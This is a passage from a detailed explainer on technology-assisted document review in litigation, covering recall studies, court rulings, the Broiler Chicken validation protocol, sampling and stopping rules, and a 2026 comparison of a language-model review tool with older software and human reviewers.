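| Football and gambling | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 23 | 35 | 50 |
| Legal matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 42 | 85 | 326 |
| Legal matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 41 |
| Legal matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
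| Legal matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 54 | 37 | 38 |
| Average | | 9 | 10 | 20 | 46 | 144 |

Simple passive learning (SPL) required about five times as much reading as continuous active learning (CAL), even with the best training set size. Simple active learning (SAL) came close to CAL with its best training set size, but the researchers identified that size in hindsight, and a lawyer would have to guess it. With 5,000 training documents, SAL required about twice as much reading as CAL.

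Some lawyers had argued that training documents must be chosen at random, because a lawyer's selection would bias the software. Cormack and Grossman replied that random selection neglects rare kinds of document. They imagined a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets in which 1 percent of each is relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but quite possibly no relevant spreadsheets, so the classifier might learn to reject all spreadsheets.

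The study has limits. CAL was based on Cormack's own method from the 2009 TREC test, and four of the eight reviews came from that test. In the real legal matters, the answer key consisted of documents that lawyers had found and handed over, so a relevant document they had missed counted as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman also expected CAL's lead over SPL to shrink in collections with a higher proportion of relevant documents. These limits cast more doubt on the small difference between CAL and SAL at its best than on the large difference between CAL and SPL.

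CAL can also fail. When the researchers started the financial forecasts review from 1,000 random documents instead of keyword results, only two were relevant, and the review then needed 637,000 documents to reach 75 percent recall. The 2015 version avoids this by starting from a document known to be relevant, but on a few topics it found almost no other relevant documents. A reviewer would probably notice such a failure and try another starting document.

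CAL could also find many documents of one kind while missing another kind entirely, which would be harder to notice. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested for this in simulations and found high recall for each aspect of a topic. CAL can also work with different types of classifier. Grossman and Cormack (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, describe an Irish lawsuit in which people reviewed the same documents with two CAL tools, one using an SVM and the other logistic regression, both linear models. Reviewers using CAL must still decide when to stop. A fall in the number of relevant documents per batch suggests that few remain, but does not show how many.

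### The courts from 2012 to 2016

In March 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* that it was now "black letter law", meaning settled law, that courts would let a producing party use TAR if it wanted to. The mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed on a protocol, and he approved it. He cited a 2014 decision by the US Tax Court, which reasoned that judges do not normally tell a party whether a paralegal or a senior lawyer should review its paper files, and so need not tell it whether to use people or computers.

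Courts still disagreed about whether a producing party had to reveal its seed set. One New York judge had ordered full access to it, except for privileged documents. A judge in Indiana found no authority to order disclosure, though he urged the company to reconsider its refusal. In a third case, between Bridgestone and IBM, the parties told the judge that some seed documents marked non-responsive were responsive, the kind of mistake that disclosure can expose.

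Peck did not need to settle the question, because Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed to disclose all the non-privileged documents in their control sets, the random samples they would use to check the software. He noted that the seed set matters much less with CAL, because each new label continues the training. A requesting party could also look for gaps in what it received, ask for an estimate of recall, or have samples of the rejected documents checked. But the estimate and the sampling depend on the producing party's cooperation or a court order. In July 2015 Peck appointed Maura Grossman as special master, an outside expert who assists the court, to handle TAR issues in the case.

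He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties might avoid it if arguing over it cost more than it saved. His concern about cost is fair, but the lawyers in the BART study found only a fifth of the relevant documents, so matching the usual standard for keywords might not mean much.

In England, Master Matthews, a High Court judge, approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in 2016. As in *Da Silva Moore*, the parties had agreed to use it. Austin notes, in an article excerpted by the website ComplexDiscovery, that Matthews quoted Peck's view that computer-assisted review seemed better than the available alternatives. An Irish court had approved TAR in 2015.

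These decisions concerned parties that wanted to use the technology, but in *Hyles v. City of New York et al* (Peck, 2016), the requesting party asked the court to impose it on the city. Pauline Hyles, a Black woman who worked for the city's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and replaced her with a white man. The city preferred keywords to TAR, citing the cost and doubting that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set. Its own salaried lawyers would do the review, so saving time would not reduce an outside firm's bill.

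Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and said he would have liked the city to use it. He still refused to order it, relying on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the producing party is best placed to choose how to search its own records. The search had to be reasonable and proportionate but did not have to use the best tool. Peck wrote that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet. If Hyles could later show that the city's production was deficient, the city might have to search again, but she would have to show this without seeing the documents its keywords had missed.

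## The Broiler Chicken protocol: what a random sample can prove, and the rare document it misses

The best evidence a requesting party in Pauline Hyles's position can hope for is a random sample of the documents the producing party rejected. In January 2018 the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, set out in detail how to draw and assess such a sample in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). The case combined lawsuits that accused American chicken producers of conspiring to raise prices. Maura Grossman, whom Peck had appointed special master in *Rio Tinto*, was also special master in this case and signed the order. The order applied much the same test whether a company used TAR or had people read everything, so TAR did not face the higher standard that Peck had warned against.

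### Rereading 3,000 documents

The test begins once a company believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The company draws a random sample from each of three groups: 500 documents marked responsive in the review, 500 that a reviewer read and marked non-responsive, and 2,000 that nobody read because the software had excluded them. The sample sizes in this table come from the order, and the other numbers are an invented example.

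| Group | Documents in group | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Read and marked non-responsive | 400,000 | 500 | 15 | 12,000 |
| Never read | 1,500,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 3,000 |

A lawyer who knows the case reads the 3,000 documents in one mixed pile, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it. The company then multiplies each group's size by the responsive share of its sample. For the unread group, that is 1,500,000 × 4 ÷ 2,000, or an estimated 3,000 responsive documents.

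Recall = 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 12,000 + 3,000) = 86%

Sampling the two kinds of rejected document separately shows where the losses happened. In the example, human reviewers missed 12,000 responsive documents and the software missed 3,000.

The 86 percent doesn't account for documents already lost to keyword culling, because the order assumes that the parties have settled whether the collection was adequate. Under the order, though, the requesting party can ask a company to apply TAR to some employees' email without culling it by keyword first.

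The lawyer who rereads the sample works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. Blind reading stops that lawyer from favouring the earlier decisions, but it can't correct a narrow idea of relevance that the whole team shares. The requesting party can partly check for this because it receives the lawyer's decision on each of the 3,000 documents. It also receives copies of the responsive, non-privileged documents that the review had missed, but not of those the lawyer again marked non-responsive. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), of the law firm Littler, link the attention the protocol received to the dispute over whether parties should disclose such samples.

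The order sets no pass mark. An estimate of 70 to 80 percent is "consistent with" an adequate review, but a lower figure may be acceptable and a higher one may not, depending on the "novelty and materiality" of what the review missed. If the two sides disagree, the special master decides. In June 2020 another federal court issued a *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) with much of the same wording.

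### How far off the estimate may be

A different random 3,000 documents would have given a different recall figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. In the example, the interval for recall runs from roughly 80 to 90 percent.

Nearly all of that width comes from the 19 responsive documents found among the rejected ones. Each of the 15 that a reviewer had rejected represents 800 documents, and each of the four that nobody had read represents 750. The sample could easily have included 8 or 24 of the reviewer-rejected documents instead of 15, which would have moved recall to about 91 or 80 percent. The sample of documents marked responsive matters much less. If it had contained 435 or 462 responsive documents instead of 450, recall would have changed by less than one percentage point.

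The unread group has the fewest hits, so its estimate has the largest relative uncertainty. Four hits are compatible with anything from about 800 to 7,700 responsive documents in that group. The order reduces this uncertainty by requiring a sample four times as large as the sample from either of the other groups. With a sample of 500, each hit would represent 3,000 documents, and the company would expect to find only one. The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) has eleven pages on how large to make the sample of documents left out of a review, and three on the size of every other sample.

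Small samples can also make a search look better than it was. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant. Another 3,000 relevant documents remain among the 100,000 it rejects, so its true recall is 25 percent. If a tester samples 100 documents from each side, the recall estimates average 31 percent. In about one test in twenty, the tester would find nothing relevant among the rejected documents and put recall at 100 percent. Webber points out that this gives people who grade their own searches and report a single figure a reason to keep the sample small. Reporting a confidence interval as well would remove much of that incentive, because the interval is wider when the sample is small.

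An elusion test, which samples only the rejected documents, takes less work. The *Da Silva Moore* protocol was to include one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives an example in which software selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and a reader finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300 from the 70,000 rejected. With 97.5 percent confidence, at most 853 of the rejected sentences are relevant. Finding one relevant sentence in the sample would have raised that limit to 1,287, and finding two would have raised it to 1,668.

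To turn that limit into a recall figure, the reader also checks 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which implies at least 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or 85 percent, with 95 percent confidence overall. The sample of rejected sentences is necessary because, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove, reading only what a search selected, however much of it, cannot put an upper limit on how much the search missed. The selected documents would look the same even if every rejected one were relevant. The BART lawyers had this problem when they judged their searches by the results.

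### When to stop reading

These tests take place after a review. During continuous active learning (CAL), reviewers often decide when to stop by using the gain curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, and the knee method stops the review after the bend. If the first 10,000 documents include 6,000 relevant ones and the next 10,000 include only 300, further reading looks unlikely to find enough relevant documents to justify the effort.

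A bend may also appear because the classifier has run out of one kind of relevant document and hasn't yet learned to find another. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, instead fit a model to the progress of the review and use it to estimate how many relevant documents remain. One version of their rule had the smallest average squared error in recall at the stopping point among the rules they tested. Like the knee method, their rule offers no statistical guarantee.

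Guaranteeing a level of recall requires a random sample. Before the review, a team can read documents at random until it has a set of relevant ones, keep that set hidden from the reviewers, and then count how many of its documents the review finds. Many teams stop as soon as the share found reaches their recall goal. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that reviews stopped this way fall short of the goal on average.

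The proof uses a huge collection in which every document is relevant and the goal is 50 percent recall. With ten hidden documents, the review stops when it reaches the fifth. Ten randomly placed documents divide the collection into eleven stretches of equal average length, so the fifth lies, on average, five elevenths of the way through. Average recall is therefore 45 percent, and about 62 percent of such reviews would stop short of the goal. With *n* hidden documents, average recall is half of *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so the average shortfall shrinks as *n* grows.

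Repeated elusion tests create a similar bias. Under a practice known as "accept on zero", a team samples the discard pile and stops the review only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Otherwise it uses the sample as training data, reads further and tests again. Suppose 1 percent of the pile is relevant, which the team considers too much. A sample of 300 will contain no relevant documents about 5 percent of the time. If further reading barely improves the pile, the chance that at least one of ten samples contains none is about 40 percent, yet a team that reported only its last test would claim 95 percent confidence.

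The Broiler Chicken order has some of this weakness. If a company's sample contains too many important documents that the review missed, the company must continue the review and repeat the validation as needed, with no correction for earlier attempts. One remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that a single test needs a sample of 299 documents, none of them relevant, to show that less than 1 percent of a pile is relevant. With ten tests, each needs 528. A company can use documents from a failed test to train the software, but it cannot then reuse them to validate the result.

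Cormack and Grossman had proposed a stopping rule whose guarantee does hold. The team hides ten randomly chosen relevant documents, and the review continues until it finds all ten. At 74 percent recall, the chance of having found them all is 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5 percent. Stopping at the tenth therefore gives 95 percent confidence of at least 74 percent recall, slightly more than the 70 percent that Cormack and Grossman claimed. But the last hidden document may rank near the bottom of the collection, and if someone labelled it relevant by mistake, the review could take a long time.

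Lewis and colleagues extended the idea to any recall goal and any number of hidden documents. For 95 percent confidence of at least 80 percent recall, their rule gives these stopping points:

| Hidden relevant documents | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 106 | 92 | 87% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A larger hidden set takes more work to assemble. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, finding 30 relevant documents requires reading about 3,000 at random. But the review can stop sooner, which often saves more work than the sampling adds. In one test on news articles, the most laborious of 100 trials with 14 hidden documents took 14 times as much work as the most laborious with 30. Lewis and colleagues add that a party obliged to hand over 80 percent of its responsive documents is no happier to hand over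 90. A minimum level of recall can therefore easily become the producing party's target.

Newer methods learn from past reviews when to stop. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, split a ranked collection into 100 batches and trained software to decide after each batch whether to stop. The software uses the share of relevant documents in the batches already read and a classifier's predictions for the rest. In training, its total reward was highest when it stopped exactly at the target.

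On three sets of medical literature reviews with a target of 80 percent recall, the method required reading about 5 percent of the documents but reached the target in only 63 to 70 percent of reviews. A more cautious version required reading 12 to 14 percent and reached the target in 90 to 93 percent of reviews. The user can choose whether to read fewer documents or reach the target more often, but the results depend on new reviews resembling the ones used for training.

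Language models have not removed the problem either. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, study searches in which a language model can write the queries and judge the documents. To compare methods, they end each search once the number of documents examined equals the number known to be relevant. They note that nobody could use this rule in practice, since it requires knowing beforehand how many documents are relevant.

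### Five documents in a million

A random sample can contain no relevant documents even when the pile it came from contains many. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance that *n* random documents include no relevant ones is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the rule of three. So if a reader finds nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000, about one document in a thousand could still be relevant, or 1,000 in a million. This limit assumes that the reader recognises every relevant document. If the reader recognises only 70 percent of them, it rises to about 1,430 in a million.

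A thousand missed documents may be tolerable if they are routine, but a critical item may be one of only a handful. Each document in a pile of a million has a 0.3 percent chance of being in a sample of 3,000. If five critical documents lie in the pile, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.997⁵, or 1.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of *m* critical documents among *N*, the sample has to be about this large:

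Sample size = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

| Critical documents in 1,000,000 | Chance that a sample of 3,000 includes any | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 451,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |

The same arithmetic applies to AI transcripts if a serious incident occurs in only a few of them.

Choosing documents more cleverly would reduce the reading only to a point. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit that applies even to an audit that picks each document based on what it has already found. Suppose an audit always passes a pile with no relevant documents, and passes a pile with five or more at most 5 percent of the time. If a pile of a million has no relevant documents, the audit must read at least 190,000 of them on average. In the proof, five relevant documents are hidden at random, and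 until the audit finds one, its results are identical to those from a pile with none. The limit applies to audits that must work wherever the relevant documents are, so an auditor can get below it only by assuming something about their location.

High recall gives limited protection too. If a search with 90 percent recall is equally likely to find any relevant document, it has a 10 percent chance of missing a given critical one and a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of five. The real risk may be higher, because people sometimes write guardedly about what matters most, as when they called the BART accident an "unfortunate situation". The Broiler Chicken protocol takes into account whether the missed documents are important, but in the example this is judged from 19 documents that represent 15,000.

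### Looking where the document is likely to be

Lawyers usually know something about where damaging documents might be. Suppose 50,000 of the million unread documents are emails that a few executives sent in the months when prices began to rise. If all five critical documents are among them, a random sample of 3,000 from that group has a 27 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 22,500 has a 95 percent chance. The company might reasonably decide to read all 50,000.

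Dividing a pile into groups and sampling each separately is called stratified sampling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to calculate a limit for each group and add the limits up, weighted by group size, so that heavy sampling in one group does not distort the total. Choosing the groups by risk is harder, because auditors can make an entry's chance of selection depend on its value in money, but an email has no such value. Sampling most heavily among the documents the classifier scored just below the cut-off will catch near misses, but it would probably overlook a critical document the classifier had badly misjudged. Reading more of the executives' emails also provides no information about the other 950,000 documents.

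A search for particular people, dates or phrases does not need to be random. If a company used keywords, the Broiler Chicken order let the requesting side propose more of them once, up to 60 days after a deadline for producing documents. By then its lawyers could have read what they had received and could cite examples to support each new term. The company could object by showing how many irrelevant documents a term would add.

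The delay is useful because lawyers often learn what to search for only by reading. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, cites a corruption case in which "chocolates" was a code word for bribes. Lawyers wouldn't have known to search for that word before working out what it meant, and a reader who came across it in a random sample might have marked the document irrelevant. A targeted search can prove that a review missed something important, but it can't estimate recall because the documents it finds are not a random sample. It also won't help with a person or event the lawyers have never heard of.

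### Whether missed documents have near-copies

Roitblat thinks courts worry too much about missed documents. Several documents often record the same fact, so a search can miss many documents without missing any facts. He supports this with a version of the rule of three. If a topic appears in none of the 50,000 relevant documents a search has found, then with 95 percent confidence it appears in fewer than 0.006 percent of relevant documents. At 80 percent recall, the search has missed 12,500 relevant documents, and a topic that rare has a 53 percent chance of appearing among them. Multiplying that by the 5 percent chance that the topic is absent from the first 50,000 gives a 2.6 percent chance that it appears only in the missed documents. At 50 percent recall, the chance is still under 5 percent.

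He also tested the idea on nearly 12 million web pages sorted into 64 topics. He shuffled the pages 2,000 times and counted how many he had to go through to find at least one page on every topic. In 95 percent of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages, or 18 percent of the collection, were enough. In a smaller test on several thousand messages, two classifiers with about 80 percent recall missed some messages but still found at least one on each of the 100 topics.

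This answer works well for information that many documents repeat, but much less well for critical items. Even the rarest topic in the web collection appeared on about 17 pages. At 80 percent recall, a fact recorded in only one relevant document has a 20 percent chance of being missed, even if the search misses documents at random. The 2.6 percent figure also applies only to a single topic with a particular rarity. By the same method, a topic about a third as common has an 8 percent chance of appearing only in the missed documents, and a large case may contain many such topics.

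Roitblat also takes the BART lawyers' satisfaction with their searches as a sign that 20 percent recall may be enough. Their satisfaction is poor evidence, since they were satisfied only because they overestimated how much they had found.

*FOMO* (2021), an earlier paper on the same analysis, considers a question lawyers and judges often ask, which is whether the missed documents might include a more probative example of a topic already found. In a price-fixing case, for example, the review might find a hundred emails that discuss a price rise but miss one recording that competitors had agreed on it. That email would add nothing to a count of topics, even though it could decide the case.

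## The Redgrave study: large language models against older software and human reviewers

The classifiers that courts approved from 2012 learned from documents that lawyers had labelled. In generative AI review, lawyers describe in writing what they want to find, and a large language model judges each document against that description. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave reported a test in which a language model found 88 percent of the responsive documents, while 24 reviewers using older software found 64 percent. In October Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the language model's advantage disappeared when they compared the two methods on an equal basis.

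### Instructions instead of labels

Redgrave tested aiR for Review, a product of the software company Relativity. A lawyer fills in a form that describes the case, lists the important people, organisations and unusual terms, and sets out what makes a document responsive. The software applies these instructions, called a prompt, to the text of one document at a time, and the model returns a score, a written reason and usually supporting quotations. A score of 4 means highly relevant, 3 relevant, 2 borderline, 1 not relevant and 0 junk, such as an empty file.

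In *Da Silva Moore*, for example, lawyers might have prompted a language model to find emails about why MSL did or did not promote a woman, but to exclude emails that only congratulated someone on a promotion. A classifier that counts words would need labelled examples of both kinds, and might still confuse them because they share so many words. Unlike a language model, it would also ignore word order.

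People still label some documents in generative AI review, but they do it to test the prompt rather than to train the model. They run a draft prompt on a small set, check the documents where the model's labels differ from theirs, and reword the prompt. In the project described in EDRM's *Case Study* (2025), an expert chose 10 to 15 documents in each category for testing the prompts. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Prompt privacy*, each revision adds detail to the prompt, including facts from witness interviews and the lawyers' theories about what would prove a claim.

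A classifier ranks the whole collection, so reviewers can stop at any point. The aiR scores sort documents into a few categories, and a lawyer can set the cutoff only between them. The model also works only from a document's text, so it can't take into account the date stored with a file, which email an attachment came with, or whether someone ticked a box on a form.

### The first tests

In December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the law firm Sidley published *Replacing Attorney Review?*, an early experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang et al., 2024), a study from Relativity and Redgrave Data, then used GPT-4 in a live legal matter, with the kind of written protocol that law firms already prepare for human reviewers. The study reported 96 percent recall and 60 percent precision from a system that had not been adapted to the case.

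Keeling, Mangum and colleagues describe a more detailed test in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They ran aiR on 1,600 emails and attachments from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. An advance excerpt of the article gave recall as 89 percent, but the final version, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), gives 83.9 percent. The figures below come from the final version.

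The team refined its prompt on two sets of 50 documents. In the first set, the model's classifications differed from the original reviewers' on six documents, and two lawyers who had led the original review agreed with the model on five of them. In the second set, the classifications differed on ten documents, and the lawyers agreed with the model on four. The same two lawyers then divided the 1,600 documents between them and found 559 responsive. The model took about 35 minutes to score all 1,600.

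| Borderline documents | Documents selected | Responsive among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 554 | 469 | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Included | 922 | 538 | 96.2% | 58.4% |

The model called 23 percent of the documents borderline, so the results depend heavily on how a lawyer treats those documents. The results probably also overstate the software's accuracy somewhat, because the two lawyers who graded it had earlier settled the disagreements that the team used to refine the prompt. The prompt therefore already reflected their idea of relevance. Keeling and colleagues write that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the attorneys and produced fewer false positives, but they give no recall or precision for the attorneys.

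The model did badly when relevance depended on something outside the text. In one category, which covered only documents from 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but also selected 76 others, largely because it couldn't use the files' dates. The team also tried aiR on specialised working papers full of templates, checklists and links, but gave up after a small sample. A further 6 percent of the document population was never given to the model because the files had no text, too little or too much.

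### 45,004 opioid documents

Keeling and three colleagues described the larger study in a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They used 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt, held in a public archive of opioid industry records. A document was responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A document that merely discussed opioid sales did not count.

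The human reviewers worked for a review company and did not know they were in a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). Relativity's older software, a form of predictive coding, ranked the documents, and the reviewers read 34,409 of them in that order. A document was to be handed over if the software had selected it and a reviewer had then marked it responsive. Reviewers later read the other 10,595, so every document had a human label.

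One lawyer spent about 18 hours on the aiR review, and nobody checked the model's selection before the researchers scored it. A subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the model's decisions and marked 73 responsive. The researchers scored both reviews against the expert's labels. The brackets in the table give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | aiR | Managed review with older software |
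|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The intervals are wide because recall is based on only 73 documents. But the two recall intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

The higher recall came with many more irrelevant documents. Scaled up to the whole collection, the percentages imply that using aiR would mean handing over about 10,100 documents, including 2,900 responsive ones, compared with about 5,400, including 2,100 responsive ones, for the managed review. Only about one in six of the extra documents from aiR would be responsive.

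In *Results Are In*, an account of the study on Relativity's blog, Keeling argues that the wider net is often worth it in high-stakes cases. He attributes the low precision partly to low richness, since only 7.3 percent of the sample was responsive. Low richness is at most part of the explanation, because teams using older software in the 2009 TREC test achieved precision of 69 to 91 percent on requests with even lower richness, between 0.3 and 1.5 percent. However, people had checked at least some of those teams' selections.

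Keeling also writes that the extra documents would go to people for "potential human review", which the 18 hours do not include. The review team read between 31 and 40 documents an hour, depending on whether the 1,123 hours cover the 10,595 documents it read later. At that pace, reading the 10,100 documents that aiR selected would take another 250 to 330 hours. The saving would still be around 70 to 75 percent, compared with the 98 percent that Keeling reports.

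The managed review's own quality check had reported 100 percent recall. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the check used the standard method of sampling the documents the review had set aside, so it could not detect responsive documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Those mistakes also became training data for the software. They accounted for nearly all the losses, since the software had put about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents in front of the reviewers.

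The Broiler Chicken protocol requires a separate sample of documents that people have read and rejected. This sample could have revealed the problem, but only if the lawyer rereading it shared the expert's idea of relevance rather than the review team's.

### Comparing like with like

Cormack and Grossman mainly object that the study compared two different tasks. In the managed review, a document was handed over only if both the software and a contract lawyer had selected it, while no contract lawyer checked aiR's selection. They recalculated recall for both tools with and without the contract lawyers' check, again using the expert's labels as the standard.

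| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

Redgrave's headline compared the 88 percent in the bottom row with the 64 percent in the top row. When contract lawyers made the final decision, neither tool could do much better than 64 percent, because those lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered responsive. The difference in the top row is three or four documents out of 73, so it is not evidence that the older software is better.

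The bottom row makes the older software look better than it was. The 97.2 percent figure appears to count everything the software sent to the reviewers, which was 76 percent of the collection. Handing over all 34,409 documents would give a precision of about 9 percent, hardly better than choosing documents at random. Cormack and Grossman accept that using the older software in this way would probably cost too much. It is more useful to compare how many responsive documents each tool finds for a given number selected, and they report that any differences on that measure are within the margin of error.

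They also tested a cheaper form of continuous active learning, which needs labels for only a sample of the collection. They trained it on the contract lawyers' labels for 2,000 documents, none of them from the expert's sample. It roughly matched aiR, whether or not they counted aiR's borderline documents as responsive. It also let a lawyer choose other cut-offs. Training and running it took eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparing the text.

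However, the 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours at the review team's pace, compared with 18 hours of lawyer time for aiR. The work of labelling or writing a prompt does not grow with the size of the collection, so for a million documents the fee for running the language model may matter more than either. Cormack and Grossman could not include that fee because Relativity declined to tell them what it charges beyond the basic subscription.

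The choice of reader again made a large difference to the scores. The expert rejected 61 percent of the documents that the contract lawyers had marked responsive. Cormack and Grossman measured how far each set of decisions overlapped with the expert's:

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, borderline documents included | 28% |
| Contract lawyers | 32% |
| Classifier trained on 2,000 of their labels | 36% |
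| aiR, borderline documents left out | 42% |

The classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers whose labels trained it did, presumably because learning from many labels averages out some individual mistakes. The best agreement came from aiR without the borderline documents. Cormack and Grossman leave this result, which favours the language model, out of their conclusions. The sample had so few responsive documents that the result could be partly luck.

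Cormack and Grossman suggest that aiR's recall may simply show that the lawyer who wrote the prompt thought like the expert. If so, the study measured how well two people agreed more than how the technologies differed. A law firm might still find this useful, because aiR would apply one well-informed lawyer's criteria to every document without 24 other people having to interpret them.

The data are also relevant to the two sides' 2021 argument about human screening. The contract lawyers raised precision from about 9 percent to 39 percent but lowered recall from 97 percent to 64 percent. If Redgrave had sent aiR's selection to the same reviewers, aiR would have lost all of its advantage in recall, though better reviewers might have preserved some of it.

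Both sides have an interest in the result. Cormack and Grossman developed the continuous active learning methods they recommend, and their test used software derived from their own earlier program. Cimplifi calls itself a neutral participant but sells AI-assisted review, and Keeling's account appeared on the website of the company whose product did well. But Redgrave gave Cormack and Grossman its data and helped them understand it, so critics could check the result in a way that is seldom possible with vendors' accuracy claims.

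Cormack and Grossman list several limits that apply to both their own analysis and the original study. Both cover one legal matter, one review team and one attempt at writing prompts that Redgrave has kept confidential. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. The opioid lawsuits also received heavy press coverage, some of which is probably in the model's training data, so the model might do worse on a dispute that nobody has written about.

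### What a stated reason is worth

After the blind test, Redgrave showed its expert the model's reasons and quotations for 151 documents that aiR had marked responsive and the expert had not. The expert changed 10 of them to responsive and another 6 to borderline. Keeling takes this as a sign that the software can help an expert catch mistakes.

Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, is more sceptical. The expert later judged that the first reading had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or about 12 percent, so the standard for the whole study was incomplete. Nobody also showed the expert arguments against the 73 documents already marked responsive, and no second expert judged whether the model's reasons were correct or only convincing. Cameron concludes that the study captured automation bias, the tendency to check a polished answer less carefully.

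The evidence doesn't show whether the software's reasons corrected the expert's mistakes or persuaded the expert to accept wrong answers. The expert left 135 of the 151 decisions unchanged, and people often change their minds on a second reading without any help from software, as the state archivist did in Cormack and Grossman's earlier research. To separate correction from persuasion, researchers would have to give some experts the documents again without the reasons, and give others equally fluent reasons for wrong answers.

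A linear classifier's explanation of its decision is exact. If "maternity" added 1.34 to an email's score, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the word's value by its weight. A language model's reason is more text that the model has generated, and it may give a sound argument for the label without describing what produced the label. In the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, Ahmadia and colleagues warn that such explanations "may be unfaithful", meaning they may misstate how the model reached its answer, and may lead reviewers to rely too much on the model.

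The reason is still useful as a claim about the document because a lawyer can check whether the quoted words appear there and whether they support the label. In the test on 1,600 documents, the software flagged one quotation that it could not find in the source. A lawyer could also delete the quoted passage and run the model again. If the label stayed the same, the passage was not necessary to the decision, although other parts of the document might support the same answer. These checks don't catch a responsive document that the model has rejected for a plausible reason, unless someone happens to read it.

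### Privilege, prices and practice

Lawyers have been slower to use software to find privileged documents, since one mistake can reveal a client's confidential legal advice to the other side. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes an antitrust case in which the law firm used a related Relativity tool on roughly 500,000 documents. A lawyer first spent almost two weeks working out whether each person and firm in the documents was on the client's side, because sharing advice with an outsider can end the privilege. The tool then sorted the documents into categories, including several for uncertain documents that needed close human reading.

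Arnold & Porter put the saving at about 75 percent of the estimated cost of having contract lawyers read everything. The firm found the categories helpful but made little use of the model's written reasons. It gives no recall figure, so its account is better evidence of cost and convenience than of accuracy. The firm also warns that the tool can be poor value for very large collections, because of a per-document fee, and for very small ones, because of the preparation required.

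Generative AI review generally costs less than human review. In ComplexDiscovery's winter 2026 survey, *The Pricing Pulse*, the most common price for AI review was between 11 and 50 cents a document, while human review commonly cost from 50 cents to more than a dollar. At those AI prices, running a model over the three million emails in *Da Silva Moore* would cost between $330,000 and $1.5 million. The defence in that case estimated that human review would cost $15 million.

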